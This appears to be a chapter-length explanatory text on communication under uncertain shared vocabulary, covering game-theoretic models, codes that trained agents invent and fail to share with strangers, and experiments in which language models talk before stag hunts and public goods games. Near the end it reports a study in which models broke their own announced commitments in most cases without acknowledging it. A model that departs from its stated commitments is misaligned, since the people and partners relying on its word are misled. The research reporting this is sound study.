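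Another example from Blume and Board shows what happens as the players learn more about each other's knowledge. It has five equally likely situations, and Susan lacks the word "east" only in the first.

| Situation | Susan's words | Roberto thinks it could be | Susan thinks it could be | Order of knowledge | Susan says "west" up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "west" | 1 or 2 | 1 | None | 1 (always) |
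| 2 | both | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | None | 0.549 |
| 3 | both | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 | First | 0.549 |
| 4 | both | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 | Second | 0.510 |
| 5 | both | 5 | 4 or 5 | Third | 0.510 |

In situations 1 and 2, Roberto can't tell whether Susan had a choice of words, so he goes to 0.420 when she says "west". In situations 2 and 3, Susan thinks he may react like this, so she uses "west" a little past the middle, up to 0.549. In situations 3 and 4, Roberto knows she has both words but not which cut-off she is using, so he goes to 0.265 instead of 0.25. That moves her cut-off in situations 4 and 5 to 0.510.

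So in situation 5, where they have third-order knowledge that Susan has both words, she still draws the line about ten metres from the best place. This barely raises their average loss, which is 0.02086, compared with 0.02083 under the best code and 0.08333 if they couldn't talk.

Blume and Board prove that in games like this one, the line is never exactly in the middle unless Susan's vocabulary is common knowledge. They assume that "west" and "east" never swap meanings from one situation to another. If Susan's best line in some situation were exactly at 0.5, Roberto's replies would have to be 0.25 and 0.75. That is possible only if she also draws the line at 0.5 in every other situation he can't rule out. The same argument applies to each of those situations, and repeating it eventually leads to the one where Susan has a single word and can't draw a line, which is a contradiction.

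### Partners with the same interests

The errors can be larger when there are few things to say. In the hardware store, the customer is equally likely to want a bow saw, a hacksaw or general information. She and the clerk both receive the payoff shown.

| Customer wants | Clerk shows a wide selection | Clerk shows a hacksaw and a bow saw | Clerk shows a hacksaw | Clerk shows a bow saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
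| A bow saw | 7 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| A hacksaw | 7 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| General information | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If it is common knowledge that she has both phrases, she should say "a bow saw" only when she wants one. When she says "a saw", the clerk shows her a hacksaw, and they average 26/3, or about 8.67.

Suppose instead that most customers know only "a saw". A clerk who is unsure of a customer's vocabulary then does best to answer "a saw" with the wide selection. A customer who knows both phrases but doubts that the clerk knows she does should say "a bow saw" when she wants either kind of saw, and he should show her both. They now average 25/3, or about 8.33. Blume and Board show that if each further order of knowledge is much rarer than the one before, the best equilibrium keeps this cruder code at every order, even for a customer and clerk who have acknowledged each other ten times.

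They nevertheless conclude that higher-order doubt hardly reduces the average payoff when interests are identical, because an equilibrium has to suit all the situations the players might be in, and those with many orders of knowledge are rare. If 99 per cent of customers know only "a saw", the loss from the cruder code averages about 0.003 per customer.

In general, the loss from a partly shared language disappears as the clerk's guess about the customer's phrases becomes reliable. Suppose she uses the best code for the phrases she actually has, and he responds as if his best guess about them were correct. Whenever he guesses correctly, they do as well as they would with common knowledge. If he is wrong one time in a hundred, they lose at most a hundredth of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, or 0.1 in this game. This limit holds regardless of what she thinks he knows or what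 he thinks she thinks. Because they have the same payoffs, the best joint plan is always an equilibrium, and it must do at least as well as this one.

This is good news for partners who share most of a language, but the proof assumes that both know the best code for every set of phrases the customer might have, even if they are unsure which phrases she has. Susan and Roberto lacked that knowledge because they had six equally good codes for their three sounds. The result also concerns only the average over situations. *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games* (Blume, 2018) shows that players may be unable to reach the best outcome in every situation even when both know that the speaker has enough messages to convey everything relevant. They can reach it if she has many spare messages compared with the number of things that, as far as she can tell, the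 listener thinks she might know.

When vocabulary is uncertain, people may also do worse than the best equilibrium, even with no reason to lie. In an experiment, Blume, Noussair and Ye (2021, *Fragile Meaning*) gave messages fixed meanings but left it uncertain which ones a sender had available. The same action was always best for both sender and receiver, and both would have earned the most by using the messages according to their meanings. Their behaviour was instead closer to an equilibrium in which receivers ignore the messages. This effect was stronger when the action that made sense without a message was the best choice for a wider range of beliefs.

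More talk could help. The customer could begin by saying "bow saw" to show that she can. Blume and Board accept that this would work in their example, but not if either phrase might be missing from her vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary would take more rounds to establish. They add that seemingly idle talk may be useful because it helps establish a common language.

### Doubt about words in a stag hunt

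Artemis and Calliope don't have identical interests, because in Aumann's game a rabbit hunter gains when her partner hunts stag. Blume and Board analyse a game with the same feature. It works as a stag hunt in a forest that has a stag only half the time, and only Artemis knows whether there is one. Her payoff is listed first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Stag present, Artemis hunts stag | 3, 3 | −10, 2 |
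| Stag present, Artemis hunts rabbits | 2, −10 | 1, 1 |
| No stag, Artemis hunts stag | −10, −10 | −10, −9 |
| No stag, Artemis hunts rabbits | −9, −10 | 1, 1 |

If it is common knowledge that Artemis can say both "stag" and "none", talk can help. In one equilibrium, she reports what she has seen, and they hunt stag together when there is one. They average 2 each, compared with 1 if they always hunt rabbits. She has no reason to falsely report a stag, because Calliope would hunt it and Artemis's payoff would fall from 1 to −9.

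Suppose Calliope is unsure whether Artemis has both words or only one of them. Calliope will hunt stag only if she is at least 11/12 sure that there is a stag and that Artemis will hunt it. But Artemis may have said "stag" because she had no other word, so Calliope can be at most 2/3 sure that there is a stag after hearing it, and she hunts rabbits instead.

An Artemis who has both words but thinks Calliope is more likely than not to have this doubt also hunts rabbits, because she fears hunting stag alone. If there is a stag, she will still use any word that might persuade Calliope to hunt it, because she gets 2 instead of 1 if Calliope does.

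Even if Calliope knows that Artemis has both words, she may think Artemis probably doesn't know that she knows. She then expects "stag" to come from someone who is about to hunt rabbits, so she hunts rabbits herself. If Artemis thinks Calliope is probably reasoning this way, Artemis also hunts rabbits, and the same argument applies at every higher order of knowledge. Blume and Board prove that both players hunt rabbits in every equilibrium, whatever finite order of knowledge they have reached. This holds even if Calliope almost always guesses Artemis's vocabulary correctly, which would have been enough for the customer and the clerk.

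The collapse happens only if speakers have a reason to lie. Blume and Board compare this game with one in which a rabbit hunter gets 0 whatever her partner does. Artemis then gains nothing by saying "stag" if she doubts that Calliope will listen. She can say "none" and hunt rabbits, so only speakers who mean "stag" say it. That game has an equilibrium in which the hunters use their words successfully once they have enough orders of knowledge.

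The proof also requires that the hunters need the message to learn whether there is a stag. It doesn't apply to Aumann's game, because both players already know there is one. Hunting stag together and hunting rabbits together both remain equilibria in that game, however little the hunters know about each other's vocabulary. But doubts about vocabulary can make talk useless in a stag hunt where one hunter has information the other needs.

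Blume and Board also work out how close to common knowledge the hunters must come. Calliope must be confident that Artemis could have said "none" to treat "stag" as a choice. If she assigns this probability b, hearing "stag" can make her at most 1/(2 − b) sure that there is a stag and that Artemis will hunt it. For this bound to reach 11/12, b must be at least 10/11. Both hunters must then be at least 10/11 sure that Calliope has this confidence, at least 10/11 sure that both of them are, and so on without end. This condition is necessary for talk to work if "stag" keeps a consistent meaning, but it doesn't guarantee success.

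### Using words without understanding them

In Blume and Board's model, a customer who doesn't know a phrase can't say it. *Partial Language Competence* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2019) instead lets people use words they don't understand. In its example, a French tourist in a Chinese restaurant can point to any line on a menu he can't read. If three-quarters of the dishes the restaurant serves are rice and the rest noodles, he expects a 75 per cent chance of rice whichever line he picks. He is right on average, but he can't tell which lines are rice. Listeners likewise draw the same conclusion from every word they don't understand.

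This ignorance can make a speaker less able to deceive. In one example, a listener decides whether to act in one of two equally likely situations. The speaker gets 1 if the listener acts and 0 if he doesn't. The listener gets 1 from acting in the good situation, −2 from acting in the bad one, and 0 from not acting. A fluent speaker would always use whichever word made the listener act, so he would learn nothing and never act, and both would get 0. A speaker who doesn't know the effect of either of her two words has no reason to prefer one. In one equilibrium, she therefore uses a different word in each situation and a fluent listener acts only in the good one, which gives each of them 1/2 on average. This shows that honest talk could persist between them, but not how it would begin, because she has no positive reason to match her words to the situations.

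Partial understanding can also hurt people with identical interests. Suppose a speaker has three words for telling a listener which of two equally likely situations they face. Each gets 1 if he responds correctly, −3 if he responds to the wrong situation, and 0 if he plays safe. He understands exactly one of the words, but she doesn't know which.

If she uses only two words, a listener who understands only the third can't tell the two she uses apart, so he plays safe. They average 2/3 instead of 1. Using all three doesn't help, because two of them must then stand for the same situation, and a listener who understands only one of those two will confuse the other with the word for the opposite situation. If she knew which word he understood, she could use it only for the first situation and use a different word for the second. He would then understand her perfectly, because a word he didn't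 recognise could only mean the second situation.

### When confusion helps

Blume shows that imperfect understanding can also benefit both players when their interests conflict. His example is Chicken, in which Pam and Leo can each yield or insist. Pam's payoff comes first.

| | Leo yields | Leo insists |
|---|---|---|
| Pam yields | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Pam insists | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

They earn the most in total if both yield, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either could then get 5 by insisting. If they understand each other perfectly, the best they can do on equal terms is a fair gamble over who insists. They can create this gamble by talking, as Pat and Chris could with "odd" and "even", and they then average 3.5 each.

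Suppose Pam is a doctor and Leo is a lawyer. At the same time, each randomly picks one of two terms from their own profession. Two of the four possible pairs of terms mean that Pam insists and Leo yields, and the other two mean the reverse. Blume calls this a jointly controlled lottery because neither player can change the odds alone. Each player has a 2/3 chance of understanding the other's terms, and neither knows whether the other has understood. A player follows the lottery if they understand the other's terms and yields otherwise.

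If the lottery assigns Leo to yield, he yields whether or not he has understood it. Pam insists if she has understood, but one time in three she hasn't, and then both yield. The same happens with the roles reversed. Both yield, only Pam insists, or only Leo insists, each a third of the time. Each player's average payoff is therefore (4 + 5 + 2)/3, or about 3.67.

Neither can gain by departing from this plan. If Pam hasn't understood the terms, she expects Leo to yield two times in three, so she gets 10/3 on average whether she yields or insists. If she has understood that it is Leo's turn to insist, the chance that he has missed this and will yield is only 1/3, so she would average 5/3 by insisting and 8/3 by yielding. The plan depends on their uncertainty about each other. If Pam knew that Leo hadn't understood, she would know that he was about to yield, and she would insist.

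Misreading a message can also lower both players' payoffs. In another of Blume's equilibria, Leo sends a random message for Pam to repeat. With these payoffs, she understands it three times in five. When she does, she repeats it and insists, and otherwise she yields. Leo yields if he sees his message repeated and insists if he doesn't. He misreads a third of her replies, so one time in five they both insist and get nothing. They average 2.8 each, less than the 3.33 they would get by randomising independently without talking.

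Blume proves that a small chance of not understanding a message can create new outcomes in any game with at least two strict equilibria, where anyone who deviates alone does worse. The stag hunt is such a game, but its new outcome is that one hunter goes after the stag alone. Confusion can't improve on the equilibrium where both hunt stag, because that already gives each hunter the highest payoff in the game. Even in Chicken, confusion helps only because Pam and Leo both know beforehand which pairs of terms mean Pam should yield and which mean Leo should.

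## Do signals that AI agents invent in training work with new partners?

In some experiments, software agents start with a message channel but no agreed meanings and must find a code by trial and error. Agents that train together often find one. A harder test is zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must work with a partner from a separate training run. The agents in these experiments share a single reward, so none gains by lying, and communication can fail only through misunderstanding.

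### How a code forms

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts by acting roughly at random, and a training program then makes the actions that earned high rewards, including sending messages, more likely. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, put pairs of agents on a small grid with two items. Each agent could see the value of only one item, and both had to pick up the more valuable one at the same moment. At every step, each could send the other one of four numbers, which meant nothing at first. The agents earned rewards only for picking up the right item, with a bonus for speed, not for communicating. After training, pairs succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

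*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game with two players. A sender sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or leave it off, with no penalty for either. A receiver sees only the light and guesses the pet. Each player gets 10 if the guess is right and −10 if it is wrong.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common. Let x be how much more likely the sender is to turn the light on for a cat than for a dog, and let y be how much more likely the receiver is to guess "cat" when the light is on than when it is off. The chance of a right guess is then

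1/2 + xy/2.

Before training, x and y are close to 0. If both happen to be 0.1, the pair is right 50.5 per cent of the time. Raising either number improves its accuracy, so training pushes both towards 1 and "on" comes to mean cat. If both happen to be −0.1, the pair is right just as often, but training pushes both towards −1 and "on" comes to mean dog. Either way, the pair ends up always guessing right. Swapping "on" and "off" in both agents' rules reverses the signs of x and y but leaves their product unchanged, so both codes earn the same reward.

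The formula also shows why some pairs never find a code. Raising x by 0.1 improves the chance of success by only half a percentage point when y is 0.1, but by five points when y is 1. The sender therefore gains little from speaking clearly until the receiver listens, and the receiver has just as little to gain from listening first.

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) tested pairs of simulated robot arms that had to move an object together when only one of them could observe the target. Silent pairs succeeded 49 per cent of the time. Pairs that had to invent a four-symbol code succeeded 56 per cent of the time, which was not a significant improvement, while pairs whose sender used a ready-made four-symbol code reached 94 per cent. When the learning pairs started with a receiver already trained on the ready-made code, they reached 86 per cent. These pairs also inherited movement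 skills and had twice as much training in total, so the trained receiver may not account for all of the improvement. The 94 per cent result shows that four symbols were enough for the task, but the agents had trouble learning to use them.

### Codes that strangers can't read

Suppose many pairs have trained separately on the cat and dog game, and half have ended up with each code. The table gives each agent's payoff when a sender meets a receiver from another pair.

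| | Receiver takes "on" to mean cat | Receiver takes "on" to mean dog |
|---|---|---|
| Sender turns the light on for a cat | 10 | −10 |
| Sender turns the light on for a dog | −10 | 10 |

Strangers average 0, the same as if the receiver had ignored the light and guessed.

Larger codes can do worse than that. In another of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, a drone sees which of four sectors holds a goal and sends symbols to a ground vehicle, which has to drive there. They trained 25 pairs separately, then tested every drone with every other pair's vehicle, for 600 combinations. Success fell from 98 per cent with the training partner to 14 per cent with a new one. A scripted vehicle that received no messages did better than the new pairings, reaching the goal 24 per cent of the time.

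Arbitrary labels are only part of the difference between separately trained codes. If they were the whole difference, as in the cat and dog game, a dictionary would restore the lost performance. Chauhan and Bera looked for the best translation between each pair of codes and found that it recovered only about 17 per cent of the loss. The symbols combined information about the goal's sector with information about which way the vehicle should steer, and different pairs of agents had apparently combined the two differently.

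Even agents that work well together may not share a language in the ordinary sense. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found that an agent which succeeded with its partner failed when they paired it with a copy of itself. It had learned one code for reading its partner's messages and another for writing its own. Training in larger groups, or partly with copies of themselves, pushed agents towards using one code for both. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) notes that when agents coordinate, most studies don't check whether they interpret messages the same way.

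Agents trained separately can differ in behavior as well as in signals. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests on teams of four that mixed agents from different training runs. Teams without messages did slightly worse as they became more mixed, probably because their members had learned to move differently. Teams with invented codes did clearly worse as they became more mixed, and one method of tying the codes to human language didn't prevent this.

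### Training with relabelled partners

The lever game, in which strangers do best to pull the one lever with a slightly smaller prize, came from the work that introduced the Other-Play training method. To use Other-Play, the designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two identical levers. In each round of training, the program applies a separate, randomly chosen relabelling to each agent's view of the game. An agent that relies on an arbitrary label then fails about as often as it would with a stranger, so training steers it towards plans that work under any labelling.

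In the cat and dog game, the program would swap "on" and "off" between sender and receiver half the time. Their chance of success would be 1/2 + xy/2 in half the rounds and 1/2 − xy/2 in the others, which averages to 1/2 whatever x and y are. Other-Play therefore removes the arbitrary code without replacing it, so the light goes unused. The 1/n proof applies to any plan that relies on private labels alone, so this isn't a flaw in the method. Hu and colleagues show that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with a different method.

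In the full version of the cat and dog game, the sender can give up 5 points to let the receiver see the pet. The pair then gets a certain 5 instead of a gamble between 10 and −10. Off-belief learning, a related method, finds this solution by training agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had made them at random. A light switched at random reveals nothing about the pet, but the receiver can still identify a pet it sees. The agents therefore stop using the free light signal and show the pet, which needs no interpretation.

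Other-Play achieves more when messages already have some fixed content. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, players see each other's cards but not their own. They can give hints about colour or rank, which are always true, but each hint uses up a move. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, treating the colours as interchangeable. The extra task in the table is predicting whether a card is playable.

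| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary training with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The best Other-Play agent also averaged 15.75 with 20 members of a board game club, compared with 9.15 for an earlier agent without Other-Play. But Other-Play didn't remove every private convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't change that rule, so the training didn't discourage it.

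### A lesson before the message

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) describes a use for relabelling in which sending a message carries no penalty. In the game, a teacher and a student first see the same three numbers, one at a time, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the numbers again and sends a symbol, and the student has to identify the number.

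Agents trained in the ordinary way ignored the lesson, because they already had a fixed code from training. They were right 39 per cent of the time with strangers, not much better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Cope and Schoots then shuffled the symbols at random before each game. This made a fixed code useless, so students learned to work out the code from the lesson, and success with strangers rose to 96 per cent. Changing 30 per cent of the symbols at random during training worked about as well.

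Of these experiments, this one comes closest to strangers building a language before they need it. The 1/n proof doesn't apply because both agents see the same number when the teacher sends its symbol, as Susan and Roberto would both see the same restaurant if she pointed at it while whistling. The agents had also all trained on games with the same timetable, so they had already learned to treat the first three symbols as a lesson.

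### When one message costs more than another

Two agents could also arrive at the same code without being taught it, if something they both know makes one code better than the rest. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) combined two such facts: some messages take more energy to send, and some meanings come up more often. The best code uses the message that takes the least energy for the most common meaning.

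A variant of the cat and dog game shows that both facts are necessary. Suppose that turning the light on may cost 1 and leaving it off is always free. The table gives the average cost of each code.

| | "On" means cat | "On" means dog |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of pets are cats, light costs 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Half of pets are cats, light costs 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two-thirds of pets are cats, light is free | 0 | 0 |

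Only in the first row is one code better, so only there can two separate designers expect to settle on the same one.

Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, tested this with five meanings, the most common of which came up 44 per cent of the time. Of the 17 available messages, one had the lowest cost, and the rest fell into four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. A sender could use any of the four messages in a group, so there were 256 equally good codes. Agents trained in the ordinary way succeeded 95 per cent of the time with their training partners but 24 per cent of the time with strangers. A training method called Other-Play taught receivers to treat messages of equal cost as synonyms, and success with strangers rose to 93 per cent.

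Other-Play needs a list of interchangeable messages. Bullard and colleagues' method finds them by training several pairs and looking for relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's. It then trains new pairs with those relabellings. This method also reached 93 per cent. They then removed the differences in cost and frequency.

| | Meanings equally common | Some meanings more common |
|---|---|---|
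| Free messages | 20% | 27% |
| Messages with unequal costs | 20% | 93% |
| Always guessing the most common meaning | 20% | 44% |

The agents never did better than guessing when messages were free, so the messages that worked were not cheap talk. Their cost gave both agents the same way to tell the messages apart. It wasn't needed to make a claim believable, as the cost of education is in the usual signalling model, because nobody doubted the sender.

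The method can fail if the agents disagree about what is common or what is costly. If a sender trained where two-thirds of pets were cats and a receiver trained where two-thirds were dogs, each would learn the best code for its own surroundings, and the receiver would misread every signal. A pair can also stay with a worse code during training. If it starts with the higher-cost code, switching together would save only 1/3 per round, but if one agent switched alone, every guess would be wrong. In the 2020 experiments with ten messages of different costs, agents succeeded with new partners only 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 15 per cent when messages had no cost. In a similar task in 2021, keeping only the best tenth of the trained pairs raised success with new partners from 42 to 96 per cent.

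Agents may also fail to notice a difference between signals that would help them interpret new partners. In a 2020 study by Bullard and colleagues, agents communicated by moving a simulated robot arm. An observer watched some of them and then tried to interpret others. With ten possible meanings, it was right 30 per cent of the time when it saw the whole movement, slightly below the 34 per cent it would have scored by always guessing the most common meaning. It was right 61 per cent of the time when it saw only how much energy the movement took, although the whole movement had also contained that information.

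### Drawings instead of symbols

Researchers have more recently looked for signals that resemble what they stand for. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) had agents communicate by drawing 20 straight lines, with no penalty for drawing. The sender saw a picture and drew it, and the receiver had to choose a picture of the same kind of thing from ten candidates. Kim trained 16 separate groups at each group size, then tested senders from one group with receivers from another.

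| Pictures | Agents in each group | Success within the group | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 95% | 22.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 95% | 89.8% |
| Small photographs | 1 | 60% | 15.7% |
| Small photographs | 64 | 60% | 46.0% |

Guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. An agent that communicates only with itself can use any scribble, but one with many partners does better with drawings that look like the picture. Kim found that larger groups produced drawings closer to reference sketches made purely for likeness, and that agents whose drawings were closer did better with strangers. People still found the drawings very abstract. Success with strangers rose much more slowly when many senders trained with a single receiver, or many receivers with a single sender.

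This is strong evidence that free messages can work between strangers, but training in a large group wouldn't be enough without the resemblance. Two groups of a thousand agents could still settle on opposite codes for the light in the cat and dog game. Hu and colleagues trained groups of agents to play Hanabi, and the agents still scored poorly with strangers. Kim's groups also shared the same network design and training pictures, so they probably judged likeness in much the same way. Agents from different developers might judge it differently.

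*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that encourages agents to focus their visual attention on the same prominent objects as their partners, which is more like following someone's gaze than reading a message. Agents trained this way coordinated better with unknown partners than agents trained with methods like Other-Play.

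A drawing could help Susan too, if she sketched the front door of the restaurant she meant. But if the three restaurants belonged to one chain and looked exactly alike, her sketch wouldn't show Roberto which one she meant.

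## What happens when language models from different developers talk before they act?

Unlike the agents in the cat and dog game, which began with no words, large language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude start with a language. Developers train them on a vast amount of human writing, so models from rival companies learn what "stag" means and what people expect of a promise. Much like the students who played the stag hunt game in Manchester and Barcelona, they can interpret each other's messages, but it is less clear whether they should believe them.

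### One word before the hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models from different developers (Mixtral, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3) play a three-round stag hunt together. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. If any hunted hare, the hare hunters got 3 points each and the stag hunters got nothing. Some groups played without communicating, while in others each model broadcast one word of its choice before every round.

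| Group | Cooperation, silent | Cooperation, one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same model families | 52.2% | 100% |

In the rounds where models cooperated, 73 per cent of the messages were the word "stag". Some models sent "together" or "cooperate", which worked less well, probably because neither word names an action in the game. Even without talking, groups with two pairs of related models cooperated about half the time. Models from one family may have similar habits, which can help them choose the same action.

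A single word has a very large effect, but this stag hunt is easier than Aumann's. A model does best to hunt stag if it is at least 30 per cent sure that all three partners will. If the partners decide independently, each needs to be about 67 per cent likely to hunt stag, compared with 87.5 per cent for Calliope's single partner. A hare hunter also gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them into hunting stag. Without positive spillovers, Aumann's objection doesn't apply. Nor does it apply to the stag hunt in which Cooper and colleagues found two-way talk so effective.

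The instructions may also explain part of the rise. Madmoun and Lahlou told the models in talking groups that their word should help them coordinate, but told those in silent groups to consider the risk that coordination would fail. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same advice, or let some groups exchange words unrelated to hunting.

Talk was less helpful when the models' interests conflicted. In a public goods game, each of four players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 of each token they contributed. Players could then pay to punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and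 punishment.

They also tried multiplying the pot by 4, so that each contributed token returned exactly one token to its contributor. Contributions then rose from 55 to 100 per cent with talk. The stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, went from 0 to 100 per cent in this version. These results are encouraging, but players lost nothing by keeping a promise to contribute, so the models had no incentive to break one.

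### A partner who always lies

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used the same stag hunt to see how models respond to a liar. In each trial, they replaced one of the four players with a short program that always said "stag" but hunted hare. Groups played five rounds and could see all that had happened in earlier ones.

The liar made success impossible, because all four players had to hunt stag, but the experiment could still show how long the others would keep trusting it. The other three hunted stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round. After they had seen the betrayal, the rate fell to 43 per cent. By the fifth round it was 38 per cent, compared with 85 per cent without a liar.

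The models differed sharply, which the average obscures. The table shows how often each one stopped choosing stag for the rest of the trial.

| Model | Groups of four | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 13 of 13 trials | 17 of 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 19 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 17 | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-4o | 13 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 of 13 | 1 of 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 18 |

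In the original four-model groups, Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points per round on average, while Qwen and Llama earned 0.45. Hunting hare was the better choice once a model had good reason to expect another betrayal. Yet after four failed hunts, Qwen reasoned that the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players", and hunted stag again. It understood the messages but gave them far too much weight relative to the players' actions.

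GPT-4o sometimes made the opposite mistake. In 8 of 13 trials with one set of partners, it hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. In one of these trials, all the players had said "stag", but GPT-4o treated differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty, which shows that models can interpret the same word differently even when they share a language.

The program would have received 3 points for hunting hare whatever it said, so lying did not raise its score. El Mir and colleagues therefore show how models react to a liar, but not whether models would lie if doing so raised their own scores.

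### Messages that some players can't see

Other trials had no liar, but El Mir and colleagues limited whose words each agent could see. In a "ring", each agent saw the words of two neighbours. In a "star", a central agent saw everyone's words and the others saw only the central agent's. They told some groups about these limits and imposed the same limits on other groups without telling them. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

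| Words each agent could see | Agents knew the arrangement | Agents didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| The central agent's | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues infer that the missing words didn't cause the failures. Agents did badly when they knew that some words were hidden, probably because they began to worry about players they couldn't hear. Agents in the silent ring had no more information than those in the ordinary ring, but nothing had prompted them to worry. Blume and Board's hunters had a similar problem, since each was unsure what the other knew about their language.

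Other differences between the two sets of instructions confound this comparison, though. The instructions that described the arrangement also asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other instructions left out the number of players. These differences seem to have mattered, because in the first row of the table both groups saw every word and still differed by 30 percentage points.

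Hiding the number of players may have made the game look easier. The agents who didn't know the arrangement also couldn't see the past actions of the players whose messages were hidden. An agent at the edge of a star could therefore conclude that it had only one partner. It would then need to be only 30 per cent sure of that partner, rather than 67 per cent sure of each of three. To isolate the effect of knowing about hidden messages, an experiment would have to tell both groups how many players there were and leave out the question about safety.

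### When lying would pay

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) used a stag hunt in which a player could gain by lying. Two stag hunters got 5 points each, and two hare hunters got 1 each. If only one player hunted stag, that player got nothing and the hare hunter got 3. As in Aumann's argument, a hare hunter did better if the partner hunted stag, here by 2 points, but the risk of hunting stag was much smaller than in Aumann's game.

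| Stag hunt | Hare hunter's gain if the others hunt stag | Confidence needed to hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann's game | 1 | 87.5% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, El Mir and colleagues | 0 | 30% that all three partners will |
| Lorè and colleagues | 2 | 33.3% |

In the experiment, 19,200 pairs of players played ten rounds each. It covered four small models, four games (including the stag hunt) and six cover stories, such as a business rivalry or a friendship. Each model played only against a copy of itself. In half of the pairs, both players sent a short sentence before each round.

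| Model | Chose stag, silent | Chose stag, with messages | Switched action between rounds, silent | Switched, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 92% | 93% | 10% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 57% | 86% | 81% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 92% | 17% | 12% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 87% | 86% | 25% | 25% |

Talk helped Qwen and Granite a great deal, mainly by stopping them from alternating between the two actions round after round, as they tended to do in silence. They alternated even in Harmony, a game where one action scores higher whatever the partner does. Gemma and Falcon didn't have this habit, and talk barely changed how often they hunted stag.

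Messages reduced switching, the study's main measure, in every game when the results for the four models were combined. The drop was 39 percentage points in the stag hunt, 44 in Harmony, 46 in the prisoner's dilemma and 52 in a version of Chicken. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and cover story, messages made play steadier in 71 and less steady in five, all of which involved friends or teammates.

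Talk raised the share of cooperative choices by 18 percentage points in the stag hunt and by 23 in the prisoner's dilemma. The increase should have been larger in the stag hunt if the models had judged messages by the sender's incentives. Repeated play can give players a reason to cooperate in either game, which complicates the comparison. Still, the pattern looks more like a general response to receiving a message than a judgement about whether to believe it.

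A follow-up analysis by Lorè and colleagues supports this reading. They took decisions from past games and changed the text that the model saw just before acting. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the predicted rate of switching by 13 percentage points. Sentences such as "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7 points when the prompt labelled them as unrelated text, but raised it by 8 points when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. Qwen responded to what its partner said, but irrelevant text had some of the same effect.

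The experiment also couldn't test promises, because players were instructed not to reveal their plans. If Artemis followed this rule, Artemis could send Calliope a friendly sentence but not "I'll hunt stag".

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether models keep their promises. They told a model that it had publicly announced an action, told it what the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for a small Qwen model to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. In most cases, the model's stated reasoning showed little or no awareness that it was breaking a promise.

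That average is less bad for coordination than it sounds, because Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves and tested every possible combination, including many that no sensible group would agree on. One of their six games was a minimum-effort game in which each player earned 3 times the group's lowest effort minus 2 times their own. Suppose a model has announced an effort of 5 and its two partners have announced 2. It would earn −4 by keeping its word and 2 by reducing its effort to 2, which wouldn't change what the others earn. If all three had announced 5, it would earn 5 by keeping its word and 4 by reducing its effort to 4. A broken promise in the first case is weak evidence of what the model would do in the second.

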